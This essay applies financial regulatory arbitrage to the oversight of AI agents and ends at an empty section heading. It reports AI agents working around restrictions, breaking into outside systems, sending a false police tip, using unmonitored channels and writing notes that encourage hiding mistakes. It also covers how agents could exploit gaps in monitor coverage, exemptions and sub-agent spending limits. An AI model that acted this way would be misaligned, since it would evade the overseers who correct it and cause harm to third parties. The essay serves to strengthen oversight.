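# Exemptions and unmonitored channels in the oversight of AI agents: lessons from regulatory arbitrage in finance

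## What regulatory arbitrage is and how the idea applies to AI agents

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies, without changing the activity's substance. The term comes from finance and tax, where companies and investors restructure deals to pay less tax, disclose less or set aside less money against losses. People who oversee AI agents face a related problem. These agents are AI systems that take actions over many steps through tools such as email or a code editor. An agent can often reach the same result by several routes, and overseers rarely scrutinize them all equally.

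Frank Partnoy's *The Law of Two Prices* (2019) repeats an early definition of regulatory arbitrage from a 1997 article, which covers financial transactions designed specifically to cut costs or capture profits arising from differences between laws. Victor Fleischer's *Regulatory Arbitrage* (Texas Law Review, 2010) widened the definition to any manipulation of a deal's structure that exploits a gap between its economic substance and its regulatory treatment. Such gaps exist because lawmakers have to define in advance, in general terms, which transactions a rule covers, and those terms never match the economics exactly.

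Fleischer's standard example is the total-return swap. A foreign investor who held shares in an American company paid a 30% withholding tax on the dividends. The investor could instead sign a contract with an investment bank. The bank paid the investor amounts equal to the dividends and any rise in the share price, and the investor paid the bank for any fall. The cash flows were almost identical to those from owning the shares, but the payments did not legally count as dividends, so the investor owed no withholding tax.

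Other gaps exist between two sets of rules. When the private equity firm Blackstone sold shares to the public in 2007, it presented itself as a passive investor for tax purposes and as an active manager under securities law. A gap can also arise when a rule changes. Fleischer cites a study of American estate taxes which found that, among people who died within two weeks of a tax change, a $10,000 saving raised the probability of dying in the lower-tax period by 1.6%, though some heirs may have changed the reported date of death.

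Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, finds "scant agreement" on which activities count as regulatory arbitrage. Murray also objects that some writers apply the term to all legal avoidance since antiquity, which encourages the view that regulation is futile.

### Arbitrage, rule-breaking and the proper use of an exemption

Suppose an office requires a manager's approval for any purchase above $500, and an employee wants a $900 projector. Leasing the projector on a contract that ends in ownership would be arbitrage, because the rule mentions only purchases. Buying it and writing $450 on the form would be rule-breaking. If the policy also exempts emergency repairs, an employee who pays a plumber $900 to fix a burst pipe without asking anyone is using the exemption as its author intended. Here and below, an exemption is a permitted exception to a rule or review that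 would otherwise apply to an action.

The line between arbitrage and rule-breaking is less clear in practice. Fleischer calls arbitrage a "perfectly legal" planning technique. Partnoy objects that the people who structure a new kind of deal usually have no ruling on it, so they are guessing how a regulator or court will later treat it. One of Fleischer's own examples supports the objection. In the late 1990s some companies backdated stock options to a day when the share price was lower, so that the options qualified for better tax and accounting treatment. Fleischer supposes that the companies' lawyers thought this was legitimate at the time, but prosecutors indicted several companies and executives for it. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, cites the legal scholar Leo Katz's word for conduct in this grey area, "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion.

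People who write rules for AI agents soon run into the same grey area. An instruction to ask before sending email does not make clear whether the agent must also ask before sending a calendar invitation that contains a message.

### Capital, risk weights and the leverage ratio

Much of the evidence on arbitrage comes from banking. A bank funds its loans partly with money it owes, such as deposits, and partly with its owners' money, which is called capital. Suppose a bank has $100 of loans, $92 of deposits and $8 of capital. If $5 of the loans go bad, the owners bear the whole loss, but if $10 go bad, the capital is gone and the depositors are $2 short. Owners tend to want less capital than depositors would, because having less raises the return on their money, so regulators set a minimum.

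The main capital minimum depends on how risky the bank's assets are. Each asset has a risk weight, the percentage of its value that counts towards the requirement. If the minimum is 8% of weighted assets, a $100 company loan with a weight of 100% needs $8 of capital, a $100 mortgage with a weight of 50% needs $4, and $100 of government bonds with a weight of 0% needs none. A single weight usually applies to a whole category, even though some assets in it are riskier than others, so a bank that wants more return for the same capital can look for the riskier ones.

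The leverage ratio is capital divided by total exposures, with no adjustment for risk. With a minimum of 3%, a bank needs $3 of capital for the $100 of government bonds after all. Regulators use the ratio as a backstop, a simple limit that applies whatever the more detailed rule requires.

### When an activity moves

Call the two routes A and B. Let R_A be the cost that oversight adds on route A, R_B the cost it adds on route B, and S the cost of switching from A to B. An activity moves from A to B when

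R_A − R_B > S

In words, it moves when the saving in oversight cost exceeds the cost of switching. Fleischer writes that restructuring a deal is rational so long as the regulatory savings outweigh the added transaction costs. The switching cost S includes more than fees. An investor who replaces shares with a swap has to understand, account for and monitor the contract, take on the risk that the bank defaults, and give up the votes that come with shares. Losing the votes is enough to keep some investors from switching.

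In an example from Partnoy, an institution owns a share priced at $100 and must hold extra capital against it at a cost of 1%, so the position costs $101 in total. An economically equivalent derivative, a contract whose value follows the share's, carries a charge of only 0.5% and costs $100.50. Switching would save the institution $0.50 before setup costs, so it switches if setting up the derivative costs, say, $0.20, leaving a gain of $0.30, but keeps the share if setup costs $0.60.

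Uncertainty about the rule reduces the expected saving. If there is a 40% chance that the regulator will end up charging the derivative like the share, the expected saving falls to $0.30, which still exceeds the $0.20 cost of switching. At 70%, it falls to $0.15 and switching no longer pays. An overseer can therefore discourage switching by reducing the expected saving or raising the cost of switching. One way to reduce the saving is to make the supervised route less burdensome, which is easy to forget because the instinct after finding a leak is to add controls.

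The condition roughly fits what banks do. Partnoy cites research by Boyson, Fahlenbrach and Stulz on trust-preferred securities, hybrids that banks could treat as debt for tax purposes and as capital for regulatory purposes. In that research, banks pressed by capital requirements engaged in more arbitrage than other banks. Partnoy also cites an estimate that growing regulatory burdens on banks account for more than half of the recent growth in shadow banking (lending by firms outside bank regulation).

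Ordinary financial arbitrage closes the price gap it exploits. If the same good sells for $1 in one market and $2 in another, traders buy it in the first and sell it in the second until the prices meet, which economists call the law of one price. Partnoy argues that regulatory arbitrage leaves the gap open. However many institutions buy the derivative, the rule still adds $1 to the cost of the share and $0.50 to the cost of the derivative. The gap lasts until somebody changes the rule, which Partnoy calls the "law of two prices". The same should hold when an AI agent has two tools and one is reviewed less strictly. Heavy use of that tool does nothing to close the gap in review, so the incentive to use it remains until the overseer acts.

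Not every switch is harmful. Where a rule's burdens outweigh its benefits, Partnoy allows that avoiding it may leave society better off, and the switching at least shows how burdensome people find the rule. Similarly, an overseer who sees an agent's work shift between tools learns something about where oversight is burdensome, even if the shift is harmless.

### From firms to AI agents

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, uses "agents" to mean advanced AI systems that can act autonomously to pursue goals. Developers build many of them by wrapping an existing generative model in software that lets it take actions. What an agent can do depends heavily on its tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which draws on evidence from 177,000 tools, traces past incidents to agents that could send email, run code or change databases. It notes that an agent with only reasoning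 tools can deceive a user but cannot act by itself.

In AI oversight, a channel is any route by which an agent can act or communicate, such as a tool, an interface or another agent. A monitor is a person or system that reviews the agent's actions and can flag or stop them. Its coverage is the share of actions on a channel that it can see. A control protocol is a set procedure for limiting and checking an agent's actions without assuming the agent is trustworthy. A simple one might let the agent read files freely but hold every payment until a person approves it.

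| In finance | In the oversight of AI agents |
|---|---|
| Firm | Agent |
| Legal form of a deal | Tool or context in which the agent acts |
| Economic substance | Effect of the action |
| Supervisor | Monitor |
| Regulatory cost | Refusals, delays and requests for approval |
| Cost of switching | Extra steps, or a worse result by the other route |
| Perimeter (who and what a rule covers) | Agents and channels under review |

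The row on legal form is the most important part of the comparison. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the European Union's AI Act, argues that an agent's actions and risks depend on its environment, tools and permissions, and it criticises rules that attach to technical components instead. If a monitor reviews the email tool but nobody reviews the calendar tool, the same message can be treated differently depending on which tool the agent uses, much as the same stream of cash was under the dividend tax. The comparison is looser in the row on cost. A firm pays its regulatory costs in money, and its accountants can add them up. An agent meets a refused request or a long wait, and it need not represent either as a cost. Law, expense, professional constraints, ethics and politics also limit human arbitrageurs, according to Fleischer, and some of these limits have no obvious counterpart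 in software.

Writers on AI policy also use "regulatory arbitrage" to describe the conduct of companies that build AI. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) surveys work on how firms might exploit loopholes in the AI Act. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes developers who move functions across organisational or national borders, or replace a regulated practice with a related but less visible one, as adapting rationally to constraints. In this usage, a company chooses how the law will classify its product, whereas an agent that changes routes is mostly avoiding rules set by its own operator.

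### Drift and deliberate avoidance

Pollman observes that definitions of regulatory arbitrage consistently include manipulation or strategic design. That element matters for blame, and Partnoy wants scholars to weigh intentions when they judge firms. It matters much less for prediction, because the switching condition depends only on routes and costs. Anything that responds to the costs will tend to satisfy the condition, whether or not it has a view about being supervised.

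Take an agent with two tools that do the same job. The monitor on the strict tool refuses one request in five, and the monitor on the lenient tool refuses one in fifty. After a success the agent keeps using the same tool, and after a refusal it tries the other. In the long run the switches in each direction must balance, so if x is the share of requests that go through the strict tool,

0.20x = 0.02(1 − x)

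which gives x = 1/11, or about 9%. Roughly 91% of the requests end up on the lenient tool, though the agent has no notion of what a monitor is. The sum would come out the same if the strict tool were merely unreliable and failed one time in five for technical reasons.

Real agents do not follow such a simple rule, and many start each task with no memory of the last. Drift could still build up through retries within a long task, notes the agent keeps between tasks, training that rewards finished work, or human operators who prefer the tool that interrupts them less. The strength of these effects will vary between systems, but their direction seems fairly safe to predict, because each one reinforces the route with the fewest refusals and delays.

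According to Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier drew a similar distinction between an AI system told to look for loopholes, for example in the tax code, and one that finds a loophole inadvertently while following its instructions. The inadvertent case concerned him more. For example, a programmer who wanted a robot vacuum to avoid objects rewarded it for not triggering its bumper sensors, and it learned to avoid triggering the sensors without avoiding the objects. In *When AIs Start Hacking*, Schneier (2021) was somewhat reassured that most human institutions are ambiguous, because examples of this behaviour then came mostly from simulations in which every rule was specified. But an agent's permissions are software, so their rules are specified in the same way.

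Similar drift occurs in finance. Nabilou (2017), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Hedge Fund Regulation*, quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that effective regulation penalises firms inside the perimeter relative to those just outside, "causing substitution flows towards the unregulated". Some firms still stay inside, which Partnoy attributes partly to differences in what firms know, expect and think is right. AI agents may differ less from one another. *How are AI agents used?* points out that their actions are often more correlated than those of the people they replace, because the agents have had similar training. Many copies of one model could well drift to the same tool at about the same time.

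In deliberate avoidance, unlike drift, the agent takes the monitor into account. It may choose a channel because coverage there is low, and it may change its behaviour when it learns that coverage has risen. Drift should respond to changes in friction, so an overseer can reduce it by making the reviewed route faster or by reviewing both routes equally. Those steps also remove some of the reward for deliberate avoidance, but an agent that wants to go unseen may accept long delays, so the overseer also needs to cover slow and awkward channels that a drifting agent wouldn't use. Both behaviours can produce the same pattern in an activity log, with fewer requests on the reviewed tool and more on the other. An overseer who waits for proof of intent before acting on that pattern will miss the drift altogether and may be slow to catch the avoidance.

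## What is known about AI agents taking less-watched routes

AI agents already take routes that their overseers did not intend. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, both published cases in 2026. It is much less clear whether agents ever choose a route because nobody is watching it. Many of the published cases come from internal tests, some run without the usual safeguards, and the companies mostly decided for themselves which cases to describe.

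### Anthropic's October report and the false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models during tests and use by its own staff. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

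The cases involving data and the fetching tool come close to regulatory arbitrage, because one route was restricted and the agent used another to get its result. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of the behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given. The switching condition in the previous section compares two routes and leaves out the option of giving up. If training rewards only finished tasks, giving up gets no reward, so once the permitted route is closed, almost any open route is worth switching to.

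The best-known case is a weaker example of an agent taking a less-watched route. On 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form and wrote that it might have information about a killing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to sign in to websites or register on them, give out personal details, buy anything or send destructive content, but that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". This was hardly arbitrage, because the model did not pass up a stricter route. The gap arose because Anthropic had set the model's limits by listing forbidden acts.

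Philadelphia police learned of the tip only because Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The website's handling of spam limited the harm, but an AI developer cannot count on that elsewhere.

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these", as quoted in Bot Mutiny. It is also changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. Turning off access removes the channel, but these tests then cannot show how an agent behaves on the live internet.

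### How long earlier cases went unnoticed

An older case took longer to find, about seven months. In July Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts (step-by-step records of a model's reasoning and actions) from cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. It found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. According to the assessment that Anthropic published on 9 September, staff identified that set in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

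Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first automated pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Four in 481 million is not a meaningful incident rate, because Anthropic deliberately searched broadly and included a great many runs that had no way to reach the internet. The result also doesn't show how common milder cases are.

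The rate was far higher in tests run under less forgiving conditions by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. An overseer whose agents have open internet access and hard tasks should probably give this figure more weight than the figure from the larger search, although few operators ask an agent to attack a network.

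Anthropic has since added live monitoring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a model that flags unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the earlier incidents, the live ones reliably caught the behaviour, but some of those that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the most serious case.

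### What OpenAI has disclosed

In July 2026, during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, but Fortune (2026) reports that the activity leading up to it began in May. OpenAI has since monitored its agents' written reasoning, tool use and actions more closely.

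In September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed another case, in which OpenAI's agents made roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. If someone checks a channel this quiet, unusual traffic should stand out.

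Part of the delay in this case was in disclosure. Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI explained that it had treated misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend, "largely as a research question" for its research publications.

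On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will disclose such behaviour, along with six reports from the previous six months. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still choose not to disclose cases.

Two of the six reports are about channels. In one, agents used an internal store of software as a message board. In the other, agents shared files through public websites although their instructions limited them to local files. Two more concern notes that models wrote for their own later work. One model wrote notes rejecting subservience to humans 27 times, and another "many" times wrote notes that encouraged hiding mistakes. The remaining two involve invented information. OpenAI had seen one of those behaviours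 as early as October 2025, eleven months before it published the report.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic monitored all its agents equally. Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) examined OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July, before later changes. Based on figures in Cross's *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (2026), about 99% of agent traffic on one internal channel was eligible for monitoring, compared with roughly 75% to 94% on another. These estimates show that the conditions for arbitrage existed, but not that any agent moved its work to the channel with lower coverage. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a disclosed instance at Anthropic of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

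### Accident, pressure to finish, or avoidance

These cases have at least three possible explanations. The agent may have accidentally misjudged where it was or what it was allowed to do. It may have had some sign that a route was off limits but taken it under pressure to finish, because the task required it. Or it may have deliberately avoided oversight, choosing the route because it was less monitored. These explanations can overlap, and more than one might apply to the same agent during a long task.

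Anthropic changed its interpretation of its first three incidents within six weeks. On 30 July it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude had regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task.

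Much of the new evidence came from staff restarting the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changing the evidence they saw and checking whether their actions changed. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When staff added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. That looks like a careless mistake about permission, which fits the explanation that the attack was an accident reasonably well in this case.

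Claude Mythos 5 behaved differently. It had repeatedly said that it was in a simulation, but clearer signs that the internet was real made no meaningful difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When staff showed the same tool outputs to other copies of Mythos 5 without the task history, those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model could apparently interpret the evidence well enough when it had no task to finish. This makes its behaviour hard to explain as a simple accident and is consistent with pressure to finish the task.

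A third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real. In most of the reruns, however, it carried on attacking, so it may have stopped in the original run by luck. Investigators should therefore be wary of judging an agent's character from a single transcript of an incident.

Some evidence from outside these incidents also supports pressure to finish as an explanation. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, found that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results over many attempts, discovered loopholes in simulated social rules without being told to look for them. Those models wrote plans for a simulator and had no monitor to hide from. However, Anthropic found that biased reasoning did not become more common during its reinforcement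 learning, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it. The pressure to finish may still be real, but its source may be more complicated than direct reward.

There is less evidence that agents avoid oversight deliberately. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that Claude had tried to evade oversight, conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents. In follow-up questions, however, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when staff told it that no outside observer would see the answer, which suggests some sensitivity to being watched. Anthropic has also published case studies in which a model pursued its own motivation against a user's instructions. Its examples of such failures include altered records and a hidden code change.

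OpenAI's notes about hiding mistakes are probably the strongest public evidence of concealment in these disclosures, but leaving something out of a report differs from moving work to another channel because fewer people watch that channel. The messages in the software store look more like a response to pressure than concealment. Forlini quotes OpenAI describing the store as "a channel for exchanging progress and requests for help". OpenAI likewise called the Hugging Face attack a by-product of its models' attempts to solve the tests.

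Developers have an interest in the milder readings, so it matters who else can examine the records. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It runs for eight weeks initially, and the two sides can extend it.

An overseer can also test the readings directly by changing one feature of a route at a time. The table shows the results to expect under each reading.

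| Change to the route | Accident | Pressure to finish | Deliberate avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| State plainly that it is off limits | Use stops | Use falls, perhaps only partly | Use falls where the agent expects review |
| Offer an approved way to finish the task | Little change | Use falls sharply | Little change |
| Raise coverage and tell the agent, with no added delays or refusals | Little change | Little change | The agent moves to a less covered route |

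The change in coverage is the most informative, because an agent has a reason to respond to coverage alone only if it is deliberately avoiding the monitor. Telling an agent about a monitor may also remind it of the rule, so a control group should get the reminder without the monitor. An agent may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, a problem discussed in the section on when to measure.

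All of this requires good records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that an agent's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, can help to identify the causes of an incident. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's chain of thought showed a plan to cheat. The Mythos 5 case is a reason not to rely on the chain of thought alone. To distinguish avoidance from the other explanations, a log would also have to show what the agent could have learned about which routes were monitored before it chose one.

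### How much risk the cases imply

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed. It also lists reasons it might be wrong, including that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes. Anthropic raised its rating of the overall risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

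The company also considers the behaviour in its four cybersecurity incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the safeguards on its released models are in place. That seems a fair defence for those incidents, but it applies less well to the milder cases in the October report, since the false police tip came from a routine task on ordinary web pages.

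In a test modelled on the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower figure means for the real world.

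METR, an outside organisation, reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based the review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

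The disagreement about why risk is low matters more to an overseer than the agreement that it is low. If risk is low because monitoring works, it can stay low as long as somebody maintains the monitoring. But if the reason is that models cannot yet do great damage, each stronger model weakens the argument, even if the oversight has not changed. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar view of a different danger, AI systems that speed up AI research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

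## Deciding what the rules attach to: the actor, the tool or the effect

Anthropic's list of forbidden acts did not cover the form its model used to send the false police tip. Anyone who writes rules for an agent has to decide what each rule attaches to. Besides an act, it can be an actor ("this agent may not spend money"), a tool ("a person approves every use of the payment tool") or an effect ("a person approves anything that commits us to pay more than $500"). Financial regulators have argued for years about a similar choice.

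### Entity-based and activity-based rules

*Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022) distinguishes activity-based rules, which constrain one activity on its own, from entity-based rules, which constrain a combination of activities inside one firm. One of the paper's examples of an activity-based rule is a cap on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the property. With a cap of 80%, a lender can advance at most $160,000 against a $200,000 house, whatever else the lender does. The capital minimum for banks is entity-based because it links how a bank funds itself to what it lends.

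The combination matters because the same activity can carry different risks in different firms. When loans go bad at a lender funded entirely by its owners, only the owners lose money. At a bank, large enough losses also reach the depositors, who may all try to withdraw at once if they fear this will happen. A rule about lending alone would treat the two firms alike. Restoy (2021), in *Regulating fintech*, uses this difference in funding to defend stricter rules for banks than for lenders that cannot take deposits.

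Borio and colleagues prefer activity-based rules when disruption of an activity is itself the danger and regulators can constrain that activity without considering the rest of the firm. They prefer entity-based rules when the danger is that a firm with several activities fails. Regulators can also use both, as when a mortgage cap and a minimum capital requirement apply to the same bank.

Supporters of activity-based rules often use the slogan "same activity, same risk, same regulation". *Canada's Stablecoin Act Violates a Golden Regulatory Rule*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, traces the slogan to the aftermath of the 2008 crisis, when regulators wanted stronger oversight of firms that behaved like banks but weren't supervised like them. Restoy says the industry proposed a shorter version first. Banks wanted technology companies that offer payments or loans to face the same rules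 they did, while regulators liked that this would leave less room for arbitrage.

Restoy accepts the slogan for consumer protection and money laundering, where there seems to be no good reason to treat providers differently. He rejects it for financial stability and wants more entity-based rules for large technology companies. Borio and colleagues object that the slogan does not specify whose failure counts as the risk. They add that even a rule about a single activity may need to be stricter for a firm that dominates that activity, because more people depend on the firm.

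For AI agents, the equivalent of an entity-based rule is one that applies to the agent rather than to each tool. Permission to read customer records is fairly harmless if the agent cannot contact anyone, as is permission to send email if it has no confidential information, but an agent with both permissions can leak the records. A rule on either tool alone would have to be strict enough to obstruct a lot of ordinary work, whereas a rule on the agent can require extra review only when it has both. The weakness of such a rule is that work can move to agents it does not cover. Borio and colleagues note that mortgage caps in practice may apply only to certain firms, notably banks, which gives borrowers and lenders a reason to do the same business elsewhere.

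### Conduits and the risk that stayed with the banks

Before the 2008 crisis, regulators attached a capital rule to the legal form of a guarantee, which proved expensive. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied the vehicles involved, asset-backed commercial paper conduits. A conduit was a separate legal entity that a sponsor, usually a large bank, set up to buy assets such as mortgages and other loans. The assets typically ran for three to five years, but the conduit funded them with commercial paper, short-term debt that mostly fell due within 30 days, so it had to keep selling new paper to repay the old. The amount of this paper outstanding in the US doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007, more than the roughly $940 billion of US Treasury bills at the time.

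The buyers, mainly money market funds, wanted very safe investments, so sponsors guaranteed the paper. Under a credit guarantee, the bank repaid investors whatever happened to the assets. US regulators treated this as equivalent to owning the assets and required the same capital. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank repaid investors only if the assets were not in default. Regulators assumed this covered temporary shortages of buyers but no credit losses, so they required no capital for it.

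But the contract defined default, and most sponsors tied it to a downgrade below investment grade or to a rise in late payments past a set level. Both happened slowly and the paper was very short-term, so investors who heard bad news could stop buying new paper and collect what they were owed from the bank long before the assets officially defaulted. The bank therefore carried nearly all the credit risk. With a capital minimum of 8%, $100 of ordinary company loans required $8 of capital if the bank held them on its own books, and none if they were in a conduit with a liquidity guarantee.

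A change in accounting rules nearly closed this gap. The energy company Enron had hidden debts in similar vehicles, and after its collapse in 2001 the US accounting standard-setter, FASB, reviewed the rules. In 2003 it directed banks to consolidate their conduits, which means reporting the conduits' assets on their own balance sheets. In July 2004, however, *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines* (2004), issued by the federal bank regulators (the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS), permanently let banks leave consolidated conduit assets out of their risk-weighted total. Banks had to hold capital against only 10% of the amount under a liquidity guarantee, or $0.80 on the $100 of loans.

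Consolidated assets would still have counted in the leverage ratio, so most large US banks kept conduits off their balance sheets by selling notes to outside investors. These notes absorbed a conduit's expected loss, the average loss that past defaults would predict. Defaults had been rare, so by one industry estimate the notes came to about 0.1% of conduit assets. The sale satisfied the accounting test, but the banks remained exposed to the far larger losses that would come in a crisis. Citibank restructured two conduits with $93 billion of paper and had less than $1 billion of conduit assets left on its balance sheet.

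Acharya and colleagues have several kinds of evidence that capital rules drove this. The market stopped growing in late 2001, around the start of FASB's review, and grew rapidly again from late 2004. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduit assets as for any others, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Elsewhere, banks with lower leverage ratios had more liquidity-guaranteed paper. No such relation appeared for paper with credit guarantees, which gave investors almost the same protection but saved the bank no capital. The last comparison is probably the most persuasive, because a bank that simply liked conduits as investments would have had little reason to care which guarantee it used.

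Sponsors also earned too little from conduits to explain their use except as a way to avoid capital requirements. Based on two banks' figures, a sponsor earned about $0.10 a year on $100 of conduit assets. Holding full capital against those assets would have cost about $0.40 a year (the 8% minimum multiplied by the extra 5% a year that shareholders expect), leaving a loss of $0.30.

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the extra interest that conduits paid on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Many investors refused to buy new paper, and by December the market had shrunk to $833 billion.

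Outside investors lost very little. Only 2.5% of the commercial paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008, and none of that had a credit or liquidity guarantee. Acharya and colleagues estimate that if conduit assets lost 5% of their value, sponsors lost $68 billion and outside investors lost $1.7 billion. If the assets lost 15%, the losses were $204 billion and $5.2 billion. These totals are only suggestive because actual loss rates are not public, but the split between sponsors and investors is much more certain. Sachsen Landesbank, a German bank with $1.3 billion of capital, had sponsored $12.5 billion of commercial paper. It could not honour its guarantees and needed a bailout within eight days.

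FASB issued new standards in June 2009 that brought many of these vehicles back onto balance sheets, starting in January 2010 for most banks. That month, in *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines* (2010), the same regulators ended the 2004 exclusion. Many of the firms and trade groups that commented wanted capital requirements to cover only a bank's contractual exposure. The regulators refused because some banks had supported vehicles beyond any contractual duty during the crisis, partly to protect their reputations. They also reserved the power to treat a vehicle as part of a bank for capital purposes, in proportion to the bank's risk from it, even if accounting standards kept it off the bank's balance sheet.

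An overseer of agents can repeat the 2004 mistake with one line in a permissions file. Suppose the file lets an agent save drafts without review because a draft isn't sent to anyone, but another program automatically sends whatever is in the drafts folder. The agent can then send messages without review, because the exemption depends on the name of the action, as the capital rule depended on the name of the guarantee.

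### Consolidated supervision and BCCI

Rules about whole firms fail in a different way if a firm's owners can divide it among several supervisors. Restoy points out that requirements for combined activities have to apply to the whole group, however it distributes those activities among its subsidiaries. Under consolidated supervision, one authority oversees the whole group, including its foreign parts. Bank supervisors had accepted this principle by the early 1980s, but it had little force until the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) failed.

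BCCI had a holding company in Luxembourg and two main banks, one registered there and one in the Cayman Islands, while its managers ran much of the business from London. For years the two banks had different auditors. No single authority was effectively responsible for the whole group, and managers hid losses by moving them between its parts. Regulators in several countries closed the group in July 1991 after auditors reported massive fraud. The following year the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, set minimum standards under which a capable home authority should supervise every international bank across its whole group. A country dissatisfied with a bank's home supervision could restrict the bank's operations or keep it out.

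BCCI is weaker evidence for consolidated supervision than the conduits are for their remedy, because BCCI's managers falsified records and would have given a consolidated supervisor false records too. Still, hiding a loss in a subsidiary is harder when somebody is comparing its accounts with those of all the other subsidiaries.

Many agents can start sub-agents and hand them parts of a task. If an operator gives every agent its own $500 spending limit and one agent starts five sub-agents, the six can spend $3,000 together. A consolidated limit would be $500 for the whole task, with every sub-agent's actions counted as the parent's. For this to work, the software that starts sub-agents has to record which agent started which. Another policy suggested by the Basel standards is to refuse requests from outside agents unless an identifiable operator is responsible for the whole group.

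### Equal rules under unequal supervisors

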